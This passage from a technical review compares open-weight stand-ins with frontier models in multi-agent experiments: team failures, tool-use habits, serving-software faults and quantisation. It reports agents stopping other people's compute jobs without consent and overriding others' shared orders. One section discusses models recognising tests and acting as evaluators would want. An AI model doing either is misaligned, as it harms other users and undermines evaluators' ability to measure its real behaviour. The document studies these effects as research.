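| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.2% | 44.9% | 89.9% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 76.3% | 67.9% | 92.1% | 82.5% |

The team did worse in all ten comparisons, so the direction of the effect held across models, but its size varied. With scattered facts, the loss ranged from 8 points for Qwen3.8-max to 36 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Putting the facts into one call nearly removed the loss for Sonnet 5 and both GPT models but made little difference for Opus 5 and Qwen. A researcher who tested this remedy only on Qwen would have missed that it works very well for Sol.

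Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 both lost about 14 points when the facts were scattered, but their agents failed in different ways. When Opus 5's agents missed a deadline, they had usually booked the patient for a later day. Sonnet 5's agents had mostly not made a booking and had offered something else, such as a place on a waiting list.

Whether communication helped or hurt was less consistent across models. Opus 5's teams did 11.5 points better when their agents could not message each other but could still read shared patient notes. For GPT-5.6 Terra, messages seemed to help by 3.2 points. That benefit may be an artefact, because Terra's agents often returned empty replies when they had no message channel, and the harness then removed those agents from the run.

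Conduct in the narrow sense varied most in an environment where researchers' agents shared a computing budget. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. A Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgments against those of humans, but the difference is so large that misjudgments probably don't explain all of it. In another environment, agents edited a shared food order or travel booking. At least one agent overrode somebody's request in 65% to 77% of runs with each of the four models tested, including Opus 5. Opus 5 therefore does not respect other people's wishes consistently across environments.

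Two further studies also found effects that had the same direction across models but differed in size. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that groups of nine agents left capacity unused with all five models tested. Giving each agent a different random number, instead of one shared by the group, reduced the loss. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a shared traffic warning made agents from three model families more likely to avoid the same road. The avoidance became permanent, by the study's definition, with the main model but not in any group from the other two families.

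Failures that arise from the situation, such as no agent being responsible for the whole task or all agents reacting to the same signal, seem to recur in many models, so a stand-in is useful for finding them. Researchers still need to measure on the target model how severe the failures are and which part of a remedy fixes them.

### If the target takes the experiment for a test

A stand-in and its target may also behave differently because only one of them recognises that the situation is artificial. Signs of this include a clinic whose patients all call on the same morning, or a prompt that lists payoffs to two decimal places. A model that notices these signs may behave as it expects an evaluator to want. If stronger models do this more often than weaker ones, it accounts for part of any difference in cooperation between a stand-in and its target.

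Fable 5's behaviour in the scripted version of Malenfant's game is hard to interpret. Its willingness to accept a loss for its partner's safety may be a stable disposition, or it may be a response to a prompt that looks like an ethics test. The explanations it gave are consistent with both.

A related problem is that a newer model's training data may include solutions to well-known games. The prisoner's dilemma is in many textbooks, and the code for GovSim has been public since 2024. An older stand-in trained before then would have to work out how to manage GovSim's shared lake cooperatively.

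An experimenter can randomly vary the hints that a scenario is a test, for instance by running the same conflict once with explicit payoffs and once as an ordinary office task, with both the stand-in and the target. If the treatment effect changes with the wording in only one of the models, recognition of the test is a likely cause, although the new wording may also have changed how the model understood the task. The experimenter can also search the agents' written reasoning for remarks about tests and ask them after the run whether they thought it was real. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the absence of such remarks is only weak evidence that it didn't.

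## Do open-weight and frontier models use tools in the same way?

In many multi-agent experiments, agents can communicate only by calling separate tools to send messages, read their inboxes, and open or change shared files. Teams built from two equally cooperative and capable models can therefore behave very differently just because one model rarely checks its inbox.

Tool use breaks down into at least five habits, and each can change the result of a team experiment:

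| Habit | How models can differ | Effect on a team |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to call | One model looks things up, another answers from what is already in its prompt | Messages stay unread, and a useful channel looks useless |
| Which tool to pick | One model searches or asks, another writes its own code | The tool under study gets little use |
| How to fill in arguments | One model gives the wrong recipient or file path | Work never reaches the teammate, which looks like a refusal to share |
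| How to react to errors | One model corrects the call, another repeats it | Agents use up their turns while teammates wait |
| When to stop | One model quits before handing in its work, another carries on until its steps run out | Teammates never get the result, or get it too late |

Failures at each step of passing a message compound. Suppose one agent in every run has a warning that raises the team's chance of success by 20 percentage points if it gets through. The sender has to call the message tool and name the right recipient, and the recipient has to open its inbox. If the target model does each of these with probability 0.95, 86% of warnings get through and the measured benefit of the channel is 17 points. If the stand-in does each with probability 0.7, only 34% get through and the benefit is 7 points. Making the rest of the task easier can fix a floor effect, but it wouldn't help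 here because the stand-in's tool-use habits weaken the treatment itself, as when patients in a drug trial don't take the drug.

### An open-weight model that matches GPT-5 on average

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared the tool use of 16 open-weight models, with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, to that of OpenAI's GPT-5. The benchmark has 30 single-agent tasks, in six tiers of five. Each tier adds one demand, and the number of steps allowed rises from 1 to 10. The agent works on a small invented database with eight tools, including ones that search records, check a constraint or submit a decision. To pass, it must give the right answer, follow the required sequence of calls and avoid forbidden behaviour, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist.

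All models got the same system prompt, with randomness in text generation switched off. Only calls in a model's own tool-calling format counted, so a model that wrote a correct call as ordinary text got no credit. The study has 16,542 scored runs: 12,000 in the main test of the open-weight models, 274 with GPT-5, and the rest in follow-up experiments.

Google's gemma4:26b had the highest overall pass rate of the open-weight models. The table compares it with GPT-5 on matched runs, with 45 in each tier except the last, which has 49.

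| Tier | gemma4:26b | GPT-5 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions without tools | 100% | 80.0% | +20.0 (8.9 to 33.3) |
| One tool call | 100% | 97.8% | +2.2 (0.0 to 6.7) |
| Two calls in sequence | 73.3% | 82.2% | −8.9 (−24.4 to 6.7) |
| Choosing the next call by the last result | 53.3% | 51.1% | +2.2 (−13.3 to 17.8) |
| Combining sources that conflict | 40.0% | 42.2% | −2.2 (−20.0 to 15.6) |
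| Long planning under lasting constraints | 0.0% | 10.2% | −10.2 (−18.4 to −2.0) |
| Overall | 60.0% | 59.6% | +0.4 (−5.1 to 5.8) |

Karmakar and Chatterjee decided in advance to call the two models equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the overall difference stayed within 10 points of zero. The interval ran from −4.0 to +5.1, so the models met that criterion.

Averaging hides Gemma's lead at the bottom of the ladder and GPT-5's at the top. Gemma's lead is doubtful because all nine of GPT-5's failures without tools came from one task, a summary that a program graded by looking for keywords. GPT-5 had paraphrased the source in terms that the program didn't recognise. Karmakar and Chatterjee reply that much smaller models passed the same task, but those models may have copied more of the original wording. If the nine runs had counted as passes, GPT-5 would have led overall by about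 3 points.

The three middle tiers matter most for teamwork because agents in a team constantly act on the result of an earlier call or reconcile conflicting reports. The differences there are small, but each interval is more than 30 points wide, so these runs can't establish that the models are equivalent.

GPT-5 was better at long planning than Gemma, which also failed all 125 of its runs in the main test. But ministral-3:8b, another open-weight model, passed 16% of its runs, slightly more than GPT-5, so this isn't a general gap between frontier and open-weight models. Pass rates are so low that a team experiment this difficult would have a floor effect with any of the three models.

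Gemma and GPT-5 also failed at long planning in different ways. The study counts each failed run once, under the first category that fits:

| Long-planning runs | GPT-5 | gemma4:26b |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 10% | 0% |
| Quit after two or more successful calls | 39% | 23% |
| Made a plan but at most one call | 24% | 0% |
| Completed only part of the task | 18% | 0% |
| Ran out of steps | 8% | 41% |
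| Called a tool that doesn't exist | 0% | 36% |

The other categories (malformed calls, wrong tools and uncategorized failures) hardly mattered here. In a team, GPT-5 agents would tend to fall silent early, while Gemma agents would keep acting without making progress. A rule that prompts silent agents to continue might help the GPT-5 team but not the Gemma team.

The follow-up experiments show that such remedies can transfer poorly between models. Telling agents that they must call the submission tool took ministral-3:8b from 0 to 5 passes out of 5 on one long-planning task, because it had been solving the task and then writing the answer as plain text. The same instruction had no effect on Gemma, Qwen3-32B, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini, which failed before they had anything to submit. Turning off written reasoning in Qwen3 models raised the pass rate for two calls in sequence by 12 points at 32 billion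 parameters, but lowered it by 12 points at 14 billion and by 9 at 8 billion. Another remedy, a prompt that divided the work into planning, execution and submission, lowered the scores of all four open-weight models tested by 5 to 33 points.

Model size was again a poor predictor of success. ministral-3:14b passed 24% of the single-call runs, while its 8-billion-parameter sibling passed 84%. mistral-small3.2:24b passed 93% of the single-call runs but only 16% of those requiring two calls in sequence. Karmakar and Chatterjee suspect this drop has to do with the template that formats the model's calls rather than with its ability.

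The overall match is with GPT-5, a frontier model released in August 2025, nine months before the study and sixteen months ago. This match is not evidence that Gemma uses tools the way GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 does.

### Comparisons with frontier models from late 2026

*Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (Thareja, Rynge et al., 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and Claude Opus 5.5 in the same harness in autumn 2026. Scientists use this harness to set up large computations in Pegasus, which runs many dependent jobs on many machines. In 12 of the 17 tasks, the agent had to build a complete project out of scripts and settings files. In the other five, it had to review a flawed project, diagnose a failure or deal with an unclear request. Another model, GPT-5.6, graded the results from 0 to 1.

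The researchers ran four of the models three or four times on each building task:

| Model | Average score for building |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.820 |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 0.761 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.670 |
| qwen-3.8-27b | 0.578 |

The best open-weight model scored 0.059 below Claude (95% interval 0.023 to 0.097). Claude may have had an advantage, because the researchers had used it to write the instructions that every model received. There was no gap on a simpler check of whether the main program ran. It ran successfully in 5 of Claude's first 12 building trials and in 25 of the 60 by the five leading open-weight models (42% in both cases).

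Of the four models, qwen-3.8-27b is the natural candidate for a local stand-in, but it stopped without writing a file in 13 of its 36 building trials. On the five tasks that called for judgment, it scored 0.666, the best of any open-weight model and not far below Claude's 0.714. It might be a good stand-in for Claude as a team's reviewer, but as a builder it would often produce nothing for the other agents to review.

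In *OpenVLHarness*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model in October 2026, and smaller open-weight models. Their harness lets a model answer questions about images with tools that, for example, locate objects, search the web or run code. Across 22 benchmarks, these tools raised the average score by 11.2 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, 12.6 for Qwen3-VL-32B and 9.9 for Astra. When an experiment's treatment is access to tools, even the size of the effect transfers quite well.

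The agreement is weaker within particular kinds of task. On the six benchmarks of general image questions, Qwen3-VL-8B gained 1.8 points and Astra gained 7.5. Astra improved on all 22 benchmarks, while Qwen3-VL-8B got worse on two. Zhou and colleagues had another model examine 9,893 of Qwen3-VL-8B's failures. On tasks that required searching, the most common cause, at 49%, was failing to make a necessary tool call. They didn't examine Astra's failures in the same way, so we don't know whether it makes this mistake less often.

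### Does the model call the tool at all?

Rewording a question can stop a model from calling a tool. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) gave six open-weight models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, questions about molecules, graphs, music, financial tables and mathematics. They put every question in five wordings that asked for the same thing but differed, for example, in the instructions for formatting the answer and in whether the question came before or after the molecule.

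The study's main measure is the spread for a pair of models:

spread = largest value of (A − B) − smallest value of (A − B)

where A and B are the two models' accuracies under the same wording. A spread of 0 means that the wording makes no difference to the comparison.

In the molecule questions, a program computes the exact answer, so a model only has to call it and pick the matching option. With a simple tool loop, where the model writes its calls as lines of text, the median spread was 0.17. When the researchers put the program's report straight into the prompt, the spread fell to 0.02. The models were about equally good at using the information, but whether they fetched it depended on the wording.

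Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split a model's accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = c × a₁ + (1 − c) × a₀

where c is the share of questions on which the model calls a tool, a₁ its accuracy when it does and a₀ its accuracy when it doesn't. Phi-4, a model from Microsoft, called a tool on 50% of the molecule questions and got 75% right overall. Models that made a call in this domain were right 97% to 100% of the time. If we take 98% for Phi-4, its accuracy without a call must have been 52%, since 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.75.

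Phi-4's call rate varied by 27 percentage points between wordings. If it went from 37% to 64%, accuracy would rise from 69% to 81% with no change in what the model does once it has the report. A rival with a constant 90% would see its lead shrink from 21 points to 9. (The formula doesn't give the benefit of forcing a call, because the questions that Phi-4 answered without one may have been easier or harder than the rest.)

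Changing the harness can sometimes remove the problem. Three of the models also ran with their native tool-calling format, and they called a tool on nearly every molecule question, whatever the wording. Describing the tools differently worked almost as well for the three models tested with that change. But in mathematics, where the tools return only intermediate results, Qwen3-8B's call rate still ranged from 24% to 84% with the native format. Call frequency also explained almost none of the variation between models in mathematics and tables, where a model has to choose the right calculation and use the result correctly.

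A wording that works well on the stand-in may not work well on another model. When the researchers ranked the five wordings by how often each model made a tool call, the models' rankings barely agreed (Kendall's W was at most 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement). Larger models weren't always more consistent across wordings. Qwen3 models with 14 billion parameters or more nearly always made a call, but the older Qwen2.5-72B did so in at most 3% of cases under one wording and at least 61% under the others.

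The study tested no frontier models, so it isn't evidence that they are steadier. Closed models also differed in how often they read a teammate's entry in the shared-memory study described earlier. Agents did so in every run with GPT-6 Astra, but in only about half of the runs with GPT-5.4-mini.

Team experiments can also use the control that puts the report into the prompt. In one version, agents have to open their inbox with a tool call, and in the other, the harness adds new messages to each prompt, as ALEM's harness does. If the stand-in benefits from communication only in the second version, its agents can use messages but don't fetch them. The first version would then underestimate the value of communication for a target model that checks its inbox reliably.

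Very small models can instead call tools too often. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) reports that a 600-million-parameter model called a tool on 65% of general questions that didn't need one, and a 1-billion-parameter model did so on 33%. Mentioning something that sounded like a tool was nearly enough to trigger a call. In a team, such a model might message the other agents constantly, and a researcher who counted messages would mistake this for cooperation.

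### Which tool, and with what arguments?

Frontier models also differ from one another in which tools they choose. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (Bansal and Balaji, 2026) recorded every step that three frontier models of early 2026 took on 124 tasks in drug discovery, materials science, genomics and scientific literature. The models could run Python code, search the web or the medical database PubMed, and query scientific databases directly.

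| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 88.6% | 83.9% | 89.3% |
| Steps per task | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Tool calls per task | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Calls that ran Python code | 54% | 97% | 80% |
| Calls that searched the web | 24% | 2% | 11% |
| Errors per task | 0.08 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

The mix of tools differs greatly, although the differences in success, steps and number of calls are not statistically significant. Claude did almost everything in code and searched the web only seven times in 124 tasks. An experiment on whether agents benefit from a better search tool could find an effect with GPT-5.4 and none with Claude, because Claude would rarely use the tool. A stand-in could therefore match its target's success rate and number of steps but still produce a different result.

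The mix might look different with real web access, because the web search in these runs was simulated and returned only what the models already had in memory. The comparison with open-weight models is also limited, because only one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, used the tools, and in only six runs. It averaged 10.3 steps but 1.7 tool calls. Bansal and Balaji describe its number of steps as comparable to that of the frontier models, but it is more than twice as high, and six runs are too few to support a conclusion either way.

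A model that picks the right tool can still fill in the call incorrectly. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* found that its two tiny models could select a search tool but dropped part of multi-word search terms. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) classified the errors of a range of models and found that most of the models often entered wrong values, while Llama-3.1-8B also made many type errors, such as passing text where the tool expects a number. A tool usually rejects an argument of the wrong type, which gives the agent a chance to correct it, but a wrong value often goes through unnoticed and can send a message to the wrong teammate.

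Some of these errors come from the instructions. In the Pegasus study, the guide gave a project's location as a full path, but the file tool expected a path relative to the working folder. The open-weight model qwen3.5-122b followed the guide literally and put its project in the right place in none of 4 trials. After the researchers reworded the guide, the model succeeded in 3 of 4. If several agents had shared a folder and followed the original wording, they would never have found each other's work.

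The format of the call also matters. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compared calls written as structured data (JSON) with calls written as short programs in 14 models. Programs raised the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra by 10.6 points each, and the accuracy of five Anthropic models by 0 to 6.5 points. But three weaker OpenAI models wrote the code for a line break instead of an actual line break, so any program longer than one line crashed. A researcher who chose a format by testing one of those three would have picked JSON, which is less accurate for Sol.

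### Errors, repetition and stopping

In the table above, Claude Opus 4.6 made about thirty times as many errors per task as GPT-5.4 and still succeeded almost as often, so it must have recovered from most of them. A single agent with plenty of steps has enough room to retry. In a team with few rounds, every failed call uses up a turn, so Claude's higher error rate could become a disadvantage.

The models also made different kinds of errors. Bansal and Balaji classified 67% of Claude's errors as tool misuse and 84% of GPT-5.4's as reasoning errors. But they detected reasoning errors by searching for phrases such as "let me correct", so this count partly reflects how readily a model comments on its own mistakes.

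Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, looked at what happens when agents get stuck. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3-Coder-Plus and Qwen3.6-27B on 90 software bugs, with and without automatic reminders, for a total of 1,350 runs. Their definitions include:

- Repetition: the agent makes exactly the same call three times in a row.
- Fixation: three successive stretches of a run closely resemble one another in features such as the tools, arguments and errors.
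- Failure inertia: the same error occurs again, and the agent has changed nothing in between.

Exact repetition occurred in 34 of the 1,080 runs with reminders, while the detector flagged fixation in 570. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 3.40 cases of fixation per 100 steps, against 1.82 for the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B, yet it repaired slightly more bugs without reminders (38 of 90 against 35). These rates are rough, because a judge model confirmed only 1,134 of the 1,841 flagged cases. They do suggest that a more successful model can fixate more often, so researchers can't infer fixation from success rates. The study included no American frontier model, so it doesn't show how often GPT-6 or Claude agents fixate.

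The reminders also show that a treatment can change a habit with little effect on the outcome. After a short reminder, agents changed their approach in 118 of 169 confirmed cases of fixation, though some would probably have done so anyway. But they repaired 105 bugs, compared with 101 without reminders, out of 270 attempts. A team experiment that adds a supervisor to interrupt fixated agents should therefore measure both fixation and the final result.

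Some agents keep calling a tool that returns nothing useful. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced their tools with versions that always answered "no information". On the questions about tables, four of the six models kept calling the empty tools until they reached the limit, in 17% to 68% of cases. In a multi-agent experiment, a model that does this would keep checking an empty inbox when its teammates have nothing to report. The experiment would then seem to show that a message channel slows teams down, but a target model that stops after one empty reply might not have this problem.

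A defect in the harness can also stop a run early. In one of Claude's trials in the Pegasus study, the agent asked a question, but the harness didn't recognise it as a question and ended the run. The trial scored 0.179 on the automatic checks. After the researchers fixed the defect, a rerun scored 0.971. They recorded 82 defects in the surrounding software that could have changed a score, 41 of which first looked like model failures.

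### A task in which most frontier models act too late

A stand-in can also be quicker to act than its target. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turns nine classic rodent experiments into small text worlds. The prompt lists the possible moves but not the goal, so a model must work out what to do from rewards and penalties. It writes its moves as text instead of making formal tool calls, but it faces the same decision about whether to act or wait.

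On average, the frontier models did better. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 86.7% of trials and the best open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in 68.0%. The order reversed in ShuttleBox, where a signal announces an unpleasant event and the animal must move to the other compartment in time. Qwen2.5-VL-32B succeeded in 95% of trials, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 60%, and most of the other frontier models in 10% to 40%.

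Bugaud suggests that frontier models are more cautious about acting early when rewards are noisy, and therefore learn too slowly for a trial of 50 steps, but the study didn't test this. Most of the frontier models had only ten trials for each way of displaying the world, and GPT-4.1 had three. Chance alone is still unlikely to explain the result, since even a model with 4 successes in 10 has a 95% interval that ends at 69%. The result doesn't extend to open-weight models in general, because the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B reached only 70%.

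If the explanation is right, a team of Qwen2.5-VL-32B agents would respond to a shared alarm sooner than a team of frontier agents, so an experiment with short deadlines that used the Qwen team as a stand-in would overestimate how well the frontier team copes. Longer trials would test the explanation, because the frontier models should catch up when given 200 steps if caution only delays learning. If they don't, something else is limiting their performance.

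## Which differences come from the serving software and not from the model?

Some apparent differences in tool use come from the serving software rather than the model. This software, such as vLLM or Ollama, loads the model's weights, generates its text and converts that text into the structured tool calls that the harness runs. The developer of a closed model sets up and tests the serving software, but researchers running a local model do this themselves, and a mistake in the setup can look exactly like a trait of the model.

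### The path of a tool call

Suppose an agent wants to ask a teammate a question. The request passes through five steps:

1. The harness sends the serving software the messages so far and a description of each tool.
2. A chat template, a small script that comes with the model, turns these into one long text, with markers that show where each turn begins and whose turn it is.
3. The model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.
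4. A parser searches the new text for a tool call in the format it expects, and copies any call it finds into a separate field of the reply.
5. The harness reads that field, runs the call and adds the result to the messages.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* documents faults at the second and fourth steps. An engineer sent about 4,000 test requests to Kimi K2, an older Moonshot AI model, running on vLLM. On the same test, Moonshot's own service had produced 1,286 valid tool calls. The vLLM installation produced 218.

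There were three causes. vLLM did not pass on a setting that the template needed, so the prompt ended before the marker that opens the model's turn. As a result, the model often continued the conversation as plain text. vLLM also converted empty messages into a list, which the template then printed into the prompt as stray code. Finally, the parser required every call to have an identifier such as "functions.search:2". When the model wrote "search:2", the parser crashed and discarded an otherwise correct call.

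Fixes raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000. About 320 calls still failed the checks, including some to tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but were no longer available. Moonshot's service prevents calls to unavailable tools by restricting which tokens the model can generate. It also corrects old identifiers before the model reads them. These repairs don't come with the downloaded weights, and outsiders can't tell which repairs a closed target model gets.

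The template and parser also have to match each other. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with the settings recommended for the wider Qwen2.5 family, and it scored 0.00 on a standard test of simple tool calls. With a template and parser made for the Coder version, the same weights scored 0.96. Replacing both recovered 196 of 200 calls, but replacing only one of them recovered none. Another extraction program found a correct call in 92 of 100 original replies, so the model had already been producing most of the calls.

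With the mismatched settings, larger models lost more calls:

| Qwen2.5-Coder model | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls reported by the server, per 100 problems | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replies with an unread call, per 100 problems | 0 | 4 | 21 | 36 | 80 |

The second row is approximate because about one in ten of the replies the program flagged contained no real call. But anyone relying on the server's count would have concluded that none of these models uses tools, whatever its size.

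On 115 customer-service tasks, the matching settings raised the number of executed calls from 0 to 636. The number of solved tasks rose only from 7 to 10, which could be due to chance. Mismatched settings can therefore distort a study of how often agents communicate, even if they hardly change how many tasks the agents solve.

Such faults have already affected which models appear in published results. *Less Is More* (2026) left Llama 70B out of one analysis partly because the parser rejected some of its calls for not being in the expected JSON format.

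A similar fault may explain why mistral-small3.2:24b fell from 93% on single calls to 16% on two calls in sequence in AgentFloor. If each call had succeeded independently 93% of the time, about 86% of the two-call runs would have passed. For the second call, the template has to write the first call and its result into the prompt. A template that does this badly would break sequences without affecting single calls. Karmakar and Chatterjee ran the open-weight models on Ollama but did not test this explanation, and the model may simply be bad at using one result to choose the next call.

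### When a request for JSON blocks every tool call

Harnesses often require an agent's answer in JSON so that a program can read its vote or its move. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that this can stop tool calls altogether. They gave six open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini a business enquiry to analyse, with instructions to search the web and a knowledge base first. Each model did the task five times under each of three conditions:

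| Model | Tools only: runs with a call | Tools and JSON: runs with a call | JSON only: valid JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on SGLang | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on vLLM | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 100% | 0% | 100% |
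| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The result came from only five runs of one task, but it held in more than 200 further queries to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The rate stayed at or near zero with simpler JSON formats, explicit instructions to use the tools, an API setting that requires a tool call, and several kinds of fine-tuning.

To guarantee valid JSON, the serving software compiles the required format into a grammar, which determines the tokens that may come next. It then masks all the others by setting their scores to minus infinity. In a toy vocabulary of four tokens, the first step might look like this:

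| Token | Probability before masking | Can JSON start with it here? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens a tool call | 0.90 | No | 0 |
| { | 0.06 | Yes | 1 |
| Sure | 0.03 | No | 0 |
| } | 0.01 | No | 0 |

In general,

new probability of token i = pᵢmᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼmⱼ

where p is the old probability and m is 1 for permitted tokens and 0 for the rest. The model favours a tool call by a wide margin, but the software has to pick the brace. Training the model to prefer tools even more would change p and leave m at 0, which explains why fine-tuning did not help.

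Li and colleagues traced this mechanism in the code of SGLang, another serving program, for Qwen models. Qwen tool calls begin with an angle bracket, and a JSON answer can't. The paper's claim that valid JSON never contains this character is too strong, since JSON allows it inside quoted text.

SGLang and vLLM used the same grammar engine, xgrammar, so their identical results don't establish the study's conclusion that the cause lies mainly in the models. Masking is a likely but unconfirmed explanation for the other call formats and the two cloud-hosted models. We also don't know how OpenAI enforces JSON for GPT-5.4-mini, so the study doesn't show that closed models in general are immune.

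The remedy is two-pass execution. In the first pass, the model can use tools and answer in any format. In the second, the software removes the tools, adds their results to the prompt and requires JSON. In the company's own system, the share of sessions with a tool call rose from 0% to 100%, with 5 to 8 calls per session, and all answers were still valid JSON. Li and colleagues don't report how many sessions they tested. The method requires an extra model call, in which the model reads the context again.

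In a team experiment, this fault could be mistaken for a finding about social behavior. Suppose four agents can question each other through a tool and must submit their votes as JSON. If agents running on a local stand-in never ask anything, while agents running on GPT-5.4-mini consult each other freely, a researcher might wrongly report that open-weight agents are overconfident or refuse to cooperate.

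In the study, some replies stated that a search was necessary without making one, and one model filled in a field with "Simulated Web Search Results". These transcripts might seem to show that the agents refused to consult anyone, but they had not refused if their questions return once the experimenter drops the JSON requirement. In that case, the final experiment should use two passes for both the stand-in and the target, so that the harness is the same.

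Restricting a model's output can also help. In one of Wang and Sang's tests, Llama-3.1-8B called the wrong tool on 22 of 100 programming problems. A strict setting that allowed only calls in the declared format eliminated these errors and raised the number of problems solved from 44 to 61.

### Quantisation can leave the score unchanged and double the errors

Researchers often quantise a local model to 4 bits so that it fits on their hardware. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, tested what this does to long tool-calling conversations. Agents handled retail and telecom requests from a simulated customer, with 456 conversations for each combination of model, domain and precision. Some of the telecom results were:

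| Model | Success, 16-bit | Success, 4-bit | Calls to unavailable tools, 16-bit | Calls to unavailable tools, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.7% | 65.4% | 19.5% | 38.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 54.2% | 50.7% | 19.3% | 23.1% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 96.3% | 96.9% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 98.2% | 96.3% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

None of the changes in success is statistically significant. The rise in errors is significant for Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.5-27B, but not in the other eight combinations of model and domain. Gemma-4-31B's score stayed flat because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation, which gave the agent time to recover. When Jang and colleagues counted only successes with at most two failed calls, the gap between 16-bit and 4-bit grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. Teams of agents that run for only a few rounds are closer to this stricter case.

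Quantisation mostly caused more of the errors that Gemma already made at full precision. Nearly all the unavailable tools it tried to call were real tools that belonged to the customer. In a team whose members have different tools, this weakness could look like agents trying to do each other's jobs.

Using 8-bit weights caused no significant harm in any combination. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, who used 8-bit weights for three models in their study of prompt wording, also found little change when they repeated those runs at 16 bits. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points in 59 of 60 comparisons and by 6 points in the other.

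No fixed correction exists for the effect of 4-bit weights. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) measured how well two small models recovered from temporary tool failures in 20 tasks. Depending on the prompt, the 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B performed between 50 points worse and 35 points better than the 4-bit version. For Llama-3.1-8B, the 8-bit version ranged from no different to 20 points better. With so few tasks, much of this spread may be noise.

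*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), which tested three models on tool use in Polish, advises against using them below 3 bits and warns that the kinds of failure differ between models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that 4-bit coding agents can keep their accuracy while using tools differently. All of this evidence comes from agents working alone, so it doesn't show how the extra errors spread through a group.

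### Shortened memory and default settings

The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Serving software often sets it far below the model's maximum to save memory. Ollama's *Context length* lists defaults of about 4,000 tokens for graphics cards with less than 24 gigabytes of memory, 32,000 for cards with 24 to 48, and 256,000 for cards with more. It recommends at least 64,000 for agents. Docker's *Configuration options* lists a default of 4,096 tokens for llama.cpp, the engine Ollama builds on, but the model's full trained length for vLLM.

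When a prompt is too long, Ollama silently drops the oldest messages, keeping the system instructions where it can. FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation* notes that Ollama records this only in the debugging log.

Suppose four agents each write 150 tokens per round, and the rules and tool descriptions take up 1,000. A window of 4,096 tokens is full after five rounds, even before leaving space for a reply. If the agents agreed in round 1 to share a resource, the agreement drops out of their prompts in round 6, and they may appear to break it. On a larger graphics card, where the default window is 32,000 tokens, the agreement would stay in their prompts for about 50 rounds. No one appears to have published a measurement of how often this has distorted team experiments.

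Sampling settings control how the software picks each token. Temperature determines how often it chooses less likely tokens, and top-p excludes the least likely ones. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend*, compared five ways of running three models with about a billion parameters. They made 33 comparisons between each of four programs and a reference, first with the most likely token chosen every time and then with each program's own defaults:

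| Serving software | Significant differences, most likely token | Significant differences, own defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face pipeline | 0 of 33 | 19 of 33 |
| LangChain | 16 of 33 | 18 of 33 |
| vLLM | 10 of 33 | 22 of 33 |
| Ollama | 20 of 33 | 27 of 33 |

The pipeline used the same loaded model as the reference, so all 19 differences come from settings and chance in sampling. Many of the differences are small and could be detected because the benchmarks contain thousands of questions. When the software always chose the most likely token, the largest average difference for any model was 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1. The benchmarks tested knowledge and social bias without tools, so these figures can't be used to predict the effect on tool calls.

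Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that wrong sampling settings caused a significant portion of the anomalous benchmark scores users had reported for Moonshot's models, but gives no percentage. Moonshot's service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons before answering. A local installation will run with whatever settings the researcher chooses or leaves at their defaults.

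### The same weights on different hosts

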